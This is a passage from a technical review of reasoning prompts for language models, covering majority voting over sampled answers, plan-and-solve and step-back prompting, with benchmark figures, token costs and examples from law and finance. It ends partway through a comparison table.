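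Althoubi also tested how reasoning affects voting within the same model by switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off. Wrong answers were more alike with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests). With Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, the chance that wrong answers agreed rose from 65% to 77%. That should weaken voting, but reasoning also left fewer questions on which voting would fail, as the share with at most three correct replies out of eight fell from 47% to 34%.

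On MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, voting over eight sampled answers raised Qwen3-8B from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The gain was about three times as large with reasoning off, when the model also had three times as many errors to correct. Across four reasoning models and four others, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups. On GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning models improved more, by 5.3 points compared with 3.5 for the others.

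Small models without a reasoning mode do worse on such questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 replies per question on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would score 25%. Voting raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet compared with a single reply, it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of its replies and the same wrong answer in 60%, a single reply has a 20% chance of being correct, while a vote of 64 has almost none. Average accuracy still rose because the typical gain where voting helped was larger than the typical loss where it hurt. Voting hurt most often in chemistry, on about two-thirds of questions for both models.

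Voting lowered accuracy on some questions but raised the average, which is what matters to someone who asks many questions. The more worrying result is that the vote was often wrong even on the questions where a model's replies agreed most. Qwen2.5-7B's vote was right on 52.5% of those questions and Llama's on 28.6%. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had found that agreement between replies tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K, and proposed using it to tell when a model was unsure.

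*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem in a stronger, closed model. In the GPQA cases where more than 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Shuffling the order of the options cut the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%, so part of the agreement was probably due to a preference for a position in the list. The exact figures are shaky because the replies came from a graduate course whose members did not record which version of the model they used. Still, a unanimous vote does not show that a specialist can skip checking the answer.

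Attempts to improve on simple voting have mostly failed. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat simple voting. Further reasoning or a program can sometimes correct a wrong majority answer, but it can also overturn a right one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts these "rescues" and "regressions" separately, since two methods with the same accuracy can differ in how many correct answers they overturn.

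Voting across different models looks more promising, because another model may not make the same mistakes as the first. On the 2025 AIME, a weighted vote of GPT-OSS-20B and the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 93.3%, against 90.0% for GPT-OSS alone, but Komiyama and colleagues chose those weights using the 2025 answers. In a fairer test, they set the weights on the 2024 questions and applied them to 2025, and the vote matched or beat the best single model in 106 of 165 trios of models. However, Ding found that models from different companies often make the same confident errors.

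### The cost

A vote over n replies uses about n times the output tokens of one reply. Users can run the replies in parallel to avoid a much longer wait, but the bill still grows. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode wrote an average of 9,458 tokens per GPQA-Diamond question, so a vote over eight replies would use about 76,000.

Extra tokens may improve accuracy more as reasoning within one reply than as several replies put to a vote. On MATH-500, one Qwen3-8B reply with reasoning on took 5,251 tokens and scored 94.8%, while eight replies with reasoning off took about 9,600 tokens and scored 89.4%. The pattern was the same for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 95.8% with one reasoning reply (4,376 tokens) and 89.8% with several non-reasoning replies (about 7,000 tokens). According to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), modern models' gains from voting level off early, and accuracy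 sometimes falls with many replies, so voting is worth using only on difficult problems.

Adaptive stopping reduces unnecessary sampling on easy questions by checking the count after each reply and stopping once the leading answer is unlikely to change. One common rule considers only the two most frequent answers and estimates the probability that the leader is the one the model would give most often, stopping when this probability reaches a threshold. At a 95% threshold, four identical replies are enough, but if one reply differs, six must agree. Using a similar scheme with GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, Komiyama and colleagues needed an average of three replies to match the accuracy of a fixed ten. A method from *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used about 70% less computation than standard voting on GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B.

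*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that when customers pay a company to run a model with adaptive stopping, a dishonest provider could add unneeded replies that look necessary. Suppose the agreed rule is to stop when any answer appears twice, and the first two replies are both A. An honest provider would stop there, but a dishonest one could generate a third reply, get C, and report the sequence as A, C, A, so that all three replies look necessary.

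The simulations used 95% as the stopping threshold. With Qwen2.5-7B on AIME questions, the trick added a median of 3 replies and a mean of 82, because a few hard questions allowed hundreds or thousands of extra replies. On GPQA, the median was zero and the mean was 18. The provider can also calculate how suspicious its sequence would look to an auditor and stop before it looks too suspicious. The study measures billing, not accuracy, and contains no accusation against any real company. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid the problem.

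### Written answers

Counting identical answers doesn't work for open-ended writing. Two legal memos with the same conclusion will hardly ever have the same wording, so each would get one vote.

Researchers have replaced exact matching in two ways. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) compares replies by meaning and returns the one most consistent with the rest. It scored within about half a point of ordinary counting on two mathematics tests and 1.5 to 2.5 points lower on trivia questions. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) breaks long replies into small statements, keeps those that recur, and merges them into a new answer. In its tests, merging beat picking one whole reply. But either method will keep a false statement if the model repeats it often.

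Voting on the parts of an argument carries a further risk in law. Under Article 10, an interference with free expression is a violation if it lacks a legal basis or is unnecessary in a democratic society. Suppose three replies assess a case as follows:

| Reply | Legal basis? | Necessary? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No violation |
| 2 | Yes | No | Violation |
| 3 | No | Yes | Violation |

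Suppose a model samples three answers on whether an interference with a right had a legal basis and was necessary. In the first, only the legal basis is missing. In the second, only the necessity is missing, and in the third, both conditions are met. A vote on the verdict gives a violation by two to one, but a vote on each condition gives a majority for both, which implies no violation. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, a problem known from courts with several judges. Anyone who uses voting on structured legal questions has to decide beforehand whether to count the verdicts or the answers to each question.

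### Combining the vote with other prompts

Voting can be used with any prompt that produces reasoning and a recognisable final answer. The original tests used few-shot chain of thought. Wang and colleagues also tried a zero-shot prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, and voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2%. It also cut the lead of few-shot prompting over zero-shot from 13.5 points to 5.2. In Kojima and colleagues' two-run version of the zero-shot prompt, each sampled chain needs a second run to extract the answer.

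With plan-and-solve, the model writes its plan and its solution in one reply, so each sample can contain a different plan. Because the program counts only the final answers, a bad plan in one reply affects only one vote.

Step-back prompting asks for the principle in a separate request, which can be made once for all n sampled solutions or repeated before each one. Asking once takes fewer requests, but the vote can't correct a wrong principle. If the model answers the gas question by recalling Boyle's law, which assumes a constant temperature, every solution will have the pressure falling to an eighth, and the vote will select that wrong answer. Asking again before each solution takes 2n requests, but the vote can then correct the error if the model gets the principle wrong only occasionally.

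## What does asking for a plan first add?

In 2023, asking GPT-3 to plan before solving raised its scores on school arithmetic by 1 to 4 percentage points over "Let's think step by step", and by 3 to 8 points with the best wording the method's inventors found. On newer models, including open-weight ones, the two prompts score about the same. Most of the benefit seems to come from working through the steps in writing, which both prompts encourage. There is little evidence from specialist work, and the main study, on software flaws, used only 30 pieces of code.

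### Three kinds of mistake

Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that introduced self-consistency, first studied the mistakes GPT-3 makes with zero-shot chain of thought. They gave it 100 questions from GSM8K and sorted its 46 wrong answers by cause. Seven had calculation errors, 12 left out a step, and 27 came from misunderstandings, a broad class that covers misread questions and incoherent reasoning.

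In the earlier example, the company's operating margin rose from 15% to 18%, so the correct answer is a rise of 3 percentage points. A model that works out 45/250 as 16% has made a calculation error. One that answers "18%" has missed the final subtraction. One that reports the 50% growth in operating income has misunderstood the question, even if its arithmetic is correct.

The basic prompt is meant to reduce missing steps. The longer version, PS+, is also meant to reduce calculation errors, and it asks the model to identify variables, work out intermediate results and pay attention to the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that overlooks a number will probably also skip the step that needs it. Both versions run the model a second time to get the final answer, like the zero-shot method of Kojima and colleagues.

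One question concerns a dance class of 20 students, in which 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. With the longer prompt, GPT-3 listed the figures and then wrote a five-step plan, which included finding how many students remain after the first group. It then calculated that 4 students take contemporary dance, 16 remain, 4 take jazz and 12 take hip-hop, and answered 60%. A solution that skipped finding the remaining students would take 25% of all 20 students and arrive at 55%.

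### The results with GPT-3

The original test covered ten question sets and one closed model, text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 than the one Kojima and colleagues used. Six sets contain arithmetic or algebra. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA test everyday knowledge. In Last Letters, the model has to join the last letters of several words, and Coin Flip is the heads-or-tails puzzle. None of the ten sets requires specialist knowledge. The few-shot prompts had eight worked examples for most of the arithmetic sets and four to seven for several others.

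| Question set | Zero-shot chain of thought | Short plan prompt | Best plan wording | Few-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| GSM8K | 56.4% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 58.4% |
| AddSub | 85.3% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| AQuA | 38.9% | 42.5% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| SingleEq | 88.1% | 89.2% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| SVAMP | 69.9% | 72.0% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.2% | 67.4% | 71.9% | 78.3% |
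| StrategyQA | 63.8% | 61.5% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| Last Letters | 64.8% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Coin Flip | 96.8% | 72.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

The best plan wording beat zero-shot chain of thought on all ten datasets and beat worked examples on four. The test had no direct-answer baseline, so these are gains over a prompt that already produces reasoning. The gains are also small next to the effect of a better model. On GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" scored 40.7% with the earlier text-davinci-002 and 56.4% with the model in this test, a rise of about 16 points. The best plan wording added another 2.9 points.

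With voting over ten sampled replies per question, the longer plan prompt still scored higher on GSM8K than zero-shot chain of thought, at 73.7% versus 70.7%.

Wang and colleagues also counted the errors again on the sample of 100 GSM8K questions:

| Wrong answers in 100 questions | Zero-shot chain of thought | Basic plan prompt | Longer prompt (PS+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 7 | 7 | 5 |
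| Missing step | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| Total | 46 | 43 | 39 |

Missing-step errors fell the most, as expected from the method's design, but only by five questions. The sample also overstates the benefit of the longer prompt, which gained 7 points on these 100 questions but 2.9 on the full test. Misunderstandings, already the largest group of errors, did not change. That matters for specialist work, where a model may plan carefully around the wrong legal test or the wrong line of the accounts.

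### How much depended on the wording

For each question set, Wang and colleagues tried between one and six wordings of their prompt and reported the best score on those same questions as the main result. The zero-shot prompt they compared it with had only one wording, so some of the reported advantage comes from picking the best wording.

Small changes in wording made a large difference on AddSub. A long prompt containing "a complete plan" and "numerical" scored 87.8%, while an otherwise identical prompt with "a plan" and "numeral" scored 92.2%, a difference of about 17 questions out of 395. No theory of planning explains that gap, which is bigger than the short plan prompt's lead over zero-shot chain of thought.

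On Coin Flip, a plain request to plan first scored 72.6%, 24 points below "Let's think step by step". The prompt that reached 99.6% had the model check at every step whether the person flips the coin and which side is now up. That procedure works only for this puzzle and was written by someone who knew how to solve it. The nearest legal equivalent would be a prompt that lists the questions an Article 10 complaint must go through. Such a prompt might well help, but any gain would come from the specific procedure, not from planning in general.

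On GSM8K, a prompt that asked the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, without a plan, scored 50.5%, almost 6 points below zero-shot chain of thought. Also asking for intermediate results raised the score to 54.8%, but only the prompts with a plan beat zero-shot chain of thought.

### The plan or the working

GPT-3's replies give some reason to doubt that the plans caused the improvement. In a sample of 100 replies, 90 contained a plan, and those with plans had fewer calculation errors and missing steps. But this is a correlation, and the solution did not always follow the plan. In one printed example, a cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones for 9 students. The plan is to subtract the number of apples from the number of students, but the calculation below it is 49 − 9 = 40, which is correct. The two printed replies for CommonsenseQA contain no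 plan, although the longer prompt raised the score on that set by 6.7 points.

A direct test appeared a year later in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). It separated planning from execution on GSM8K, a harder version of GSM8K with awkward numbers, and two sets of logic problems. The model first wrote its plan in a formal language: a Python program for the mathematics, and a set of logical statements for the rest. It then had to do one of three things with the plan:

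- give the answer straight away;
- work through the plan step by step in writing;
- pass the plan to a program that executes it, such as a Python interpreter.

For many models and question sets, planning first and then answering immediately did not produce most of chain of thought's gain over answering directly. The model also had to work through the steps, especially in mathematics. In most settings, running the plan in a program beat working through the steps in writing, with or without a separate plan.

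For example, the plan for the margin question, "45/250 − 30/200", is complete and correct, but a model that must answer at once still has to do two divisions and a subtraction without writing anything down. A financial analyst can avoid this by having the model write the formula and calculating the result in a spreadsheet. This rarely works for legal analysis, because no program can carry out a step such as "decide whether the interference was necessary".

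Planning did little for open-ended writing either. In the same study, models planned free-form replies before writing them, and a second model graded each one from 1 to 5. The share scoring at least 4 rose only slightly, even though the questions included mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

### Newer models

Yin and Carenini (2025) used plan-and-solve as one of several baselines for their own method in *Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis*. Their main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, with one greedy reply per question. The first column below gives results for prompting with the question alone, which is not a true direct-answer baseline.

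| Test | Question alone | Plan-and-solve | Zero-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in over 50 subjects) | 67.7% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 76.9% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| Bamboogle (questions that combine several facts) | 44.8% | 45.6% | 46.4% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 56.0% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.0% |
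| Average | 56.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |

Plan-and-solve beat ordinary chain of thought by less than half a point on three tests and trailed it by 0.8 and 1.8 points on the other two. Preet and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between the two methods on ten multiple-choice sets, where plan-and-solve beat the direct answer by 4.61 points and ordinary chain of thought beat it by 4.41.

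Yin and Carenini's own prompt targets the misunderstandings that planning did not reduce. It reads "Let's analyze the intent of the question and then answer", and most replies begin by restating the question. It averaged 61.1%, 0.7 points above chain of thought. On the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Falcon3-7B, it led by 1.1 and 0.5 points. A prompt can apparently reduce misunderstandings a little, but not enough to make the choice between prompts important.

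*Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison for reasoning models. It tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on five mathematics sets. Both prompts ended with the same request to reason step by step, and the plan-and-solve prompt differed only in putting the longer planning instruction before it. Across the 20 combinations of model and test, plan-and-solve scored higher in seven, lower in seven and the same in six. No gap exceeded 3.3 points, the equivalent of one AIME question.

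Their measure is generous, because it counts a question as solved if any of five replies is right. The largest model scored 99% on MATH-500, which left little room to improve. It had more room on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers, but asking for a plan first raised its score only from 70.1% to 71.0%. Reply length didn't change either. On MATH-500, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote about 4,400 tokens per question with both prompts. A reasoning model already lays out the problem without being asked, so asking it to do so changes little.

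The reasoning did get shorter when a different model extracted the facts. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5 mini turn each question into a short list of facts and a restated question, and gave the Qwen3 models only that list. On MATH-500, the 32-billion-parameter model then needed about 2,300 tokens and kept its score of 99%. On AIME, the same change lowered the scores of the three larger models by 3 to 10 points. Extraction also needs a capable model. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote its own lists on MATH-500, about 1% had a valid format and its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 24.4%.

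Plan-and-solve did about as well as chain of thought on one test of planning problems. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the model must write a sequence of actions, each valid only if its preconditions hold. Of 40 solvable tasks, GPT-4o solved 57.5% when asked directly, 77.5% with chain of thought and 75.0% with plan-and-solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 45.0%, 62.5% and 65.0%, respectively. The two prompts therefore differ by one task for each model, in opposite directions. Neither prompt helped the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. These are all closed models, but the pattern matches the open-weight results.

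### Specialist tasks

In law, the closest test is *LegalAgentBench* (2024), which compares ways of running an agent, a model that can call tools such as a search of legal databases. Its plan-and-solve agent scored lower overall than ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and can change course after each result. With Llama-3.1-8B, plan-and-solve scored 0.673 out of 1 and ReAct scored 0.702. The gap was wider for the three other models with complete results. This may be because a model that plans before searching has to guess what it will find. With Llama, however, ReAct used over five times as many tokens and scored lower on the writing tasks (0.593 against 0.664). The comparison covers only agent methods, so it doesn't show whether a plan helps a model that answers a legal question in one reply.

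The best result for plan-and-solve on specialist work comes from computer security. *QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen et al., 2025) tested whether five models could tell if real code contained a security flaw. Three of the models have open weights: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Llama-3-8B and a small version of Phi-4. The code came from 15 known flaws in four projects, including Linux, with one sample from before each flaw was fixed and one from after. Each model saw four prompts: a plain question, the same question with "Let's think step by step", a decomposition prompt that set out fixed steps, and plan-and-solve.

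Plan-and-solve scored highest overall when counting only replies with both the right verdict and the right reason, and it most clearly helped GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B. The decomposition prompt was the most consistent across models, while the others sometimes lowered the scores of smaller models. On average, the three structured prompts raised the number of correct verdicts by roughly 6 to 10%.

The ranking could easily change in a larger test, because with only 30 pieces of code, one changed verdict moves a score by more than 3 points. The reply format is another problem. Safdar and colleagues' sample prompt asks for "Yes" or "No" first, then a reason of under 50 words. If the plan-and-solve runs kept that order, the model gave its verdict before it wrote any reasoning, so a plan could hardly have influenced it. The decomposition prompt, by contrast, puts a step for understanding the code before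 the verdict.

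## What does asking for the general principle first add?

In its inventors' 2023 tests, step-back prompting beat "Let's think step by step" on high-school physics and chemistry with all three models, by 0.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The largest lead was about a dozen questions. In tests published since 2025, the method has mostly matched or done worse than ordinary chain of thought. Its largest gains came on questions about dates and careers, where the model could also read retrieved passages. Few tests cover law or finance.

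### Two requests

Zheng and colleagues call the two requests of step-back prompting abstraction and reasoning. For science questions, the first prompt tells the model that it is an expert and asks for the concepts and principles involved in solving the problem. It includes an example question with its principles, then the new question, and ends with "Principles Involved:" for the model to complete. The second prompt gives the new question and the principles from the first reply, and asks the model to solve the problem "step by step by following the principles". It also includes an example with a full solution.

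In the chemistry example, an unknown chloride is dissolved in water, and adding lead nitrate produces 0.0050 moles of solid lead chloride. The task is to find the mass of chloride in the sample. The listed principles are precipitation reactions, molar mass and the limiting reactant. The calculation comes next. Each mole of lead chloride contains two moles of chloride, so the sample contained 0.010 moles, and 0.010 × 35.45 gives 0.355 grams.

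Step-back prompting adds a list of principles to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, since its second request is itself a chain-of-thought prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that giving more than one example did not raise accuracy on the physics questions, and they used a single example elsewhere. Later users often give no examples. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the first request just asks for 6 to 12 constraints and invariants of the problem.

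The factual question "Which team did Thierry Audel play for from 2007 to 2008?" becomes a question about all the teams he played for in his career. Some questions have no useful broader version. In one of the five examples for StrategyQA, the question is whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal, and the "step-back question" is the same sentence.

### Broader questions and smaller ones

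Step-back prompting differs from methods that split a question into parts, such as plan-and-solve or least-to-most prompting, which has the model solve a series of simpler questions in order. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a question about who employed Steve Jobs in 1990. Step-back prompting first asks the broader question of his employment history. Splitting usually produces several narrower questions, in this case what he was doing in 1990, whether he had a job, and who employed him. Many narrow questions can lead to the same broader one.

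In an Article 10 case, the broader question would be when a state may lawfully restrict expression, and the answer would apply to every such case. Splitting the case into smaller questions would produce ones about this applicant, this law and this penalty, which a lawyer also needs to answer.

Song and Zheng (2024), in *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models*, match operations such as splitting and abstraction to types of question. They recommend splitting a question that compares Japanese and German growth rates, since the figures are on record and only need collecting. For a question that requires inference from many sources, they recommend using abstraction and splitting together. They give abstraction a secondary role when the question is whether a company's growth looks sustainable from its earnings report, because the model must first settle what "sustainable" means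 and then choose a framework for judging it. The survey does not test these recommendations against each other.

### School physics and chemistry

The main science results come from MMLU exam questions. Zheng and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-2L, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama2-70B on the high-school physics (151 questions) and chemistry (203 questions) sets. The models didn't use retrieval, and the scores are averages over five runs.

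| Model and subject | Question alone | Zero-shot chain of thought | One-shot chain of thought | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L, physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-2L, chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4, physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 79.3% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4, chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama2-70B, physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama2-70B, chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% |

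Step-back prompting scored highest in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama2-70B on chemistry, where a prompt with one worked example scored higher. On physics, the second-best prompt for Llama2-70B was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 60.4% and is not in the table.

On GSM8K, PaLM-2L scored 84.3% with step-back prompting and 84.4% with zero-shot chain of thought, compared with 75.8% when given only the question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the principles of school word problems, such as addition and subtraction, are too simple to need recalling.

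Two failures of the question-alone prompt cast some doubt on what step-back fixed in physics. One question describes water flowing at 18 m/s through a pipe 2 cm wide and asks for its speed where the pipe widens to 3 cm. PaLM-2L answered "12 m/s" and then gave the correct formula, 18 × (2/3)², which equals 8. On the ideal-gas question, it also named the right law after giving a wrong answer. Since the model produced the right principle both times without being asked for it, any prompt that makes it reason before answering might have corrected both answers. If so, step-back's advantage over chain of thought has to come from other questions.

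### How many questions the gain comes to

PaLM-2L's 6.8-point gain in physics is about 10 questions out of 151. GPT-4's lead over zero-shot chain of thought is two or three questions in physics and less than one in chemistry. The paper gives standard deviations for its five runs, mostly 0.4 to 2 points, but these measure only how much the score varies when the same questions are rerun, not the larger uncertainty about how the prompts would compare on a different set of 151 questions.

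The error analysis allows an estimate for PaLM-2L's physics result. Step-back corrected 20.5% of the answers and spoiled 11.9%, which on 151 questions must mean 31 and 18. (The net gain of 13 differs a little from the five-run average.) If b answers improve and c get worse out of n, the standard error of the gain is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(31 + 18 − 13²/151) / 151 ≈ 4.6 percentage points

A 95% margin is about twice that, so the gain is 8.6 points, plus or minus 9. If the two prompts were equally good, 49 changed answers would split at least as unevenly as 31 to 18 about 9% of the time. This is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% threshold.

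The paper gives no such counts for the other rows. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions gives margins of error of roughly 7 to 11 points, which are somewhat too wide. Step-back's gain over the question alone exceeds the margin in four of the six rows, but its lead over the best competing prompt never does. The consistency across rows is some evidence, but the rows are not six independent tests because all three models answered the same questions.

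### Where the remaining errors arose

Zheng and colleagues then read every physics question that PaLM-2L still got wrong with step-back and sorted the causes into five classes. One class, principle errors, covers wrong or incomplete lists of principles from the first request. The other four (factual mistakes, mathematical mistakes, losing track of the question, and faulty reasoning) occur in the second. More than 90% of the errors came from the second request, so of about 40 wrong answers, no more than four were due to the principles.

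In a typical mathematical error, the model had to find the weight of an astronaut on a planet with twice the Earth's mass and twice its radius, given that the astronaut weighs 800 newtons on Earth. The model gave the correct formula, gravity = G × mass / radius². Doubling both mass and radius multiplies gravity by 2/4, so the astronaut should weigh 400 newtons. The model wrote out the fraction but wrongly simplified it to the Earth's gravity and answered 800.

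In the printed example of a principle error, two spheres with charges of +5e and −6e touch and then separate. The model's output gave the principle that total charge stays the same, and its answer included both +3e with −4e and +1.5e with −2.5e as possible final charges. It left out the rule that charge comes in whole multiples of e, which excludes the second pair.

Asking for the general principle first may work better in high-school physics than in some other fields, because the subject has a short list of named laws that textbooks repeat often. Choosing which line of precedent governs a contract dispute is harder, and the share of principle errors could be much higher there. Nobody seems to have repeated this error analysis on legal questions.

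### What retrieval contributed

The paper's best-known result is a 27-point gain on TimeQA, a set of 5,226 questions about who held a post or which team someone played for in a given period. Much of the gain comes from retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt.

| PaLM-2L on TimeQA | All | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
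| Question alone | 41.5% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 40.8% | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| Retrieval with the original question | 57.4% | 67.8% | 46.8% |
| Step-back | 66.0% | 70.4% | 61.6% |
| Step-back plus retrieval | 68.7% | 75.2% | 62.3% |

Ordinary retrieval supplies 15.9 of the 27.2 points. Step-back adds the other 11.3, well above the margin of error, which is under 2 points with this many questions. Its addition is largest on the hard half, at 15.5 points. A search for a player's whole career tends to find a passage that includes the season in question, which a search for one team in one season can easily miss.

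The fourth row, plain "Step-Back", is harder to interpret. In the method section, the final prompt contains passages found with both the original question and the broader step-back question, but it is not clear whether this row uses the step-back passages. If it does, the 66.0% reflects better searching. If it doesn't, the model gained over 24 points by recalling a career before picking out a year, which would be much stronger evidence for the prompt itself.

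Gains were smaller on other factual tests. On SituatedQA, which asks questions as of a given date, retrieval raised PaLM-2L's score from 54.3% to 59.3%, and adding step-back prompting raised it to 61.0%. On StrategyQA, step-back prompting without the extra retrieval scored 82.7%, slightly below the score from prompting with the question alone.

A broader search can also lower accuracy. In *RAISE*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models split graduate-level science questions from GPQA into parts, name a principle for each part, and search Wikipedia with that principle. Compared with naming the principles and not searching, this lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.4% to 43.4% for Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), and left GPT-4o mini at 42.4%. One part asked for the reduced mass of a two-atom molecule. The step-back query described reduced mass as a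 quantity that appears in the two-body problem, which is true but doesn't help with the calculation. The query from the paper's own method contained the formula, m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). A broad statement about physics often lacks the equation that the problem needs, whereas the answer to a broad question about someone's career includes the narrower fact.

### Newer models

*Forest for the Trees* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct retest on an open-weight model, using Llama3-70B and questions from three other MMLU sets. Every method except asking the question alone used two worked examples, built from the same question-and-answer pairs, and scores are averaged over five runs.

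| Llama3-70B | College physics | College chemistry | Clinical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 55.9% | 53.6% | 80.6% |
| Few-shot chain of thought | 66.9% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| Step-back | 66.5% | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plan-and-solve | 67.9% | 56.0% | 78.6% |
| Least-to-most | 68.0% | 60.6% | 79.0% |

In college physics, step-back prompting scored 10.6 points higher than the question alone, and chain of thought scored 11.0 points higher. The physics and chemistry sets have only about 100 questions each, so the two prompts differ by a single question in both. In clinical knowledge, however, step-back lowered Llama3-70B's score by 6.4 points compared with the question alone. It also scored 2.8 to 4.8 points below chain of thought on this model and on both versions of GPT-3.5 that Liao and colleagues tested. Zheng and colleagues had warned that some questions, such as what the speed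 of light is, have no general principle to step back to. Many clinical questions may be of that kind, because answering them depends on remembering a fact such as a normal range.

Liao and colleagues' own method abstracts the situation instead of the law. The model first restates the whole problem in general terms and then outlines a strategy. With Llama3-70B, this beat chain of thought by 3.7 to 5.0 points in the three subjects. It may be a better form of abstraction, but the evidence comes from a single team testing its own prompt, and the method scored 3.6 points below chain of thought on clinical questions with one of the GPT-3.5 models.

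Before adding any search, Oh and colleagues also compared splitting a question into parts with splitting it and naming a principle for each part, which isolates the effect of the principles. On GPQA's 198 questions, adding principles led Llama-3.1-8B to answer four more questions correctly, Mistral Small one fewer and GPT-4o mini six fewer. Llama scored 28.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its small gain is weak evidence that the principles helped.

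*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* compares step-back prompting, which has the model list the rules first, with chain of thought and direct prompting on planning tasks. Across four closed models, the average share of plans in which every action was allowed was 43% with step-back, 42% with direct prompting and 51% with chain of thought. All four models solved fewer tasks with step-back than with chain of thought, and GPT-4o solved 57.5% with step-back, the same as with no reasoning prompt. Although a plan fails as soon as one action breaks a rule, listing the rules first gives the model nothing new because the task description already states them all. The difficulty lies in keeping track of what each action changes. Step-back used about 3,000 tokens per task, compared with 4,300 for chain of thought and 1,500 for direct prompting.

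Preet and colleagues did not include step-back among the eight techniques they tested. The most similar one, Self-Generate, has the model write a background document on the question and then use it to answer. It lowered accuracy by 2.95 points on average and was the only technique with a consistent effect whether or not the models were already reasoning. A whole document gives more room for error than a line or two of principles, but the result is a reason not to assume that self-written context always helps. None of the step-back tests described here used a reasoning model.

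### Law and finance

There is little evidence for specialist fields outside science. *Re-TASK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) included step-back among the baselines for two Chinese-language tests, one predicting the sentencing range in 200 criminal cases and the other answering 178 multiple-choice questions from finance courses. The tests used open-weight models from the Qwen1.5, Yi-1.5 and Llama3-Chinese families.

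They focused on a different remedy, which was to put specialist knowledge and examples of its use in the prompt. They argue that chain of thought fails on specialist tasks because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or can't apply it. In the sentencing task, the prompt can include the guidelines for grading a victim's injuries and a case graded according to them, before the model decides on a sentence. They report improvements on the legal task of 45% with Yi-1.5-9B and 24.5% with Llama3-Chinese-8B.

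Step-back prompting relies on the model to recall the rule, and it doesn't flag when the model recalls another country's rule or an old version of the right one. A lawyer or analyst who knows which rule applies can skip the first request and paste the rule into the second. When the user doesn't know, the first request at least shows which rule the model picked, so a specialist can check it before reading the rest.

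## How far can a reported gain be trusted?

Chain of thought clearly helps with mathematics, but small differences between methods or between models are much less certain. In a November 2026 test by Ariel and colleagues, the median of 29 open-weight models scored 50 percentage points higher on GSM8K with zero-shot chain of thought than when asked for the answer alone. But some results moved by more than ten points when the researchers changed how they obtained the direct answer, how a program read the replies, or the length limit on replies. Most differences between the five methods are smaller than that.

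### Five papers, five baselines

The five original papers can't be combined into one ranking, because each team measured its gain from a different starting point.

| Method and source | Models | Questions | Baseline | GSM8K, baseline → method |
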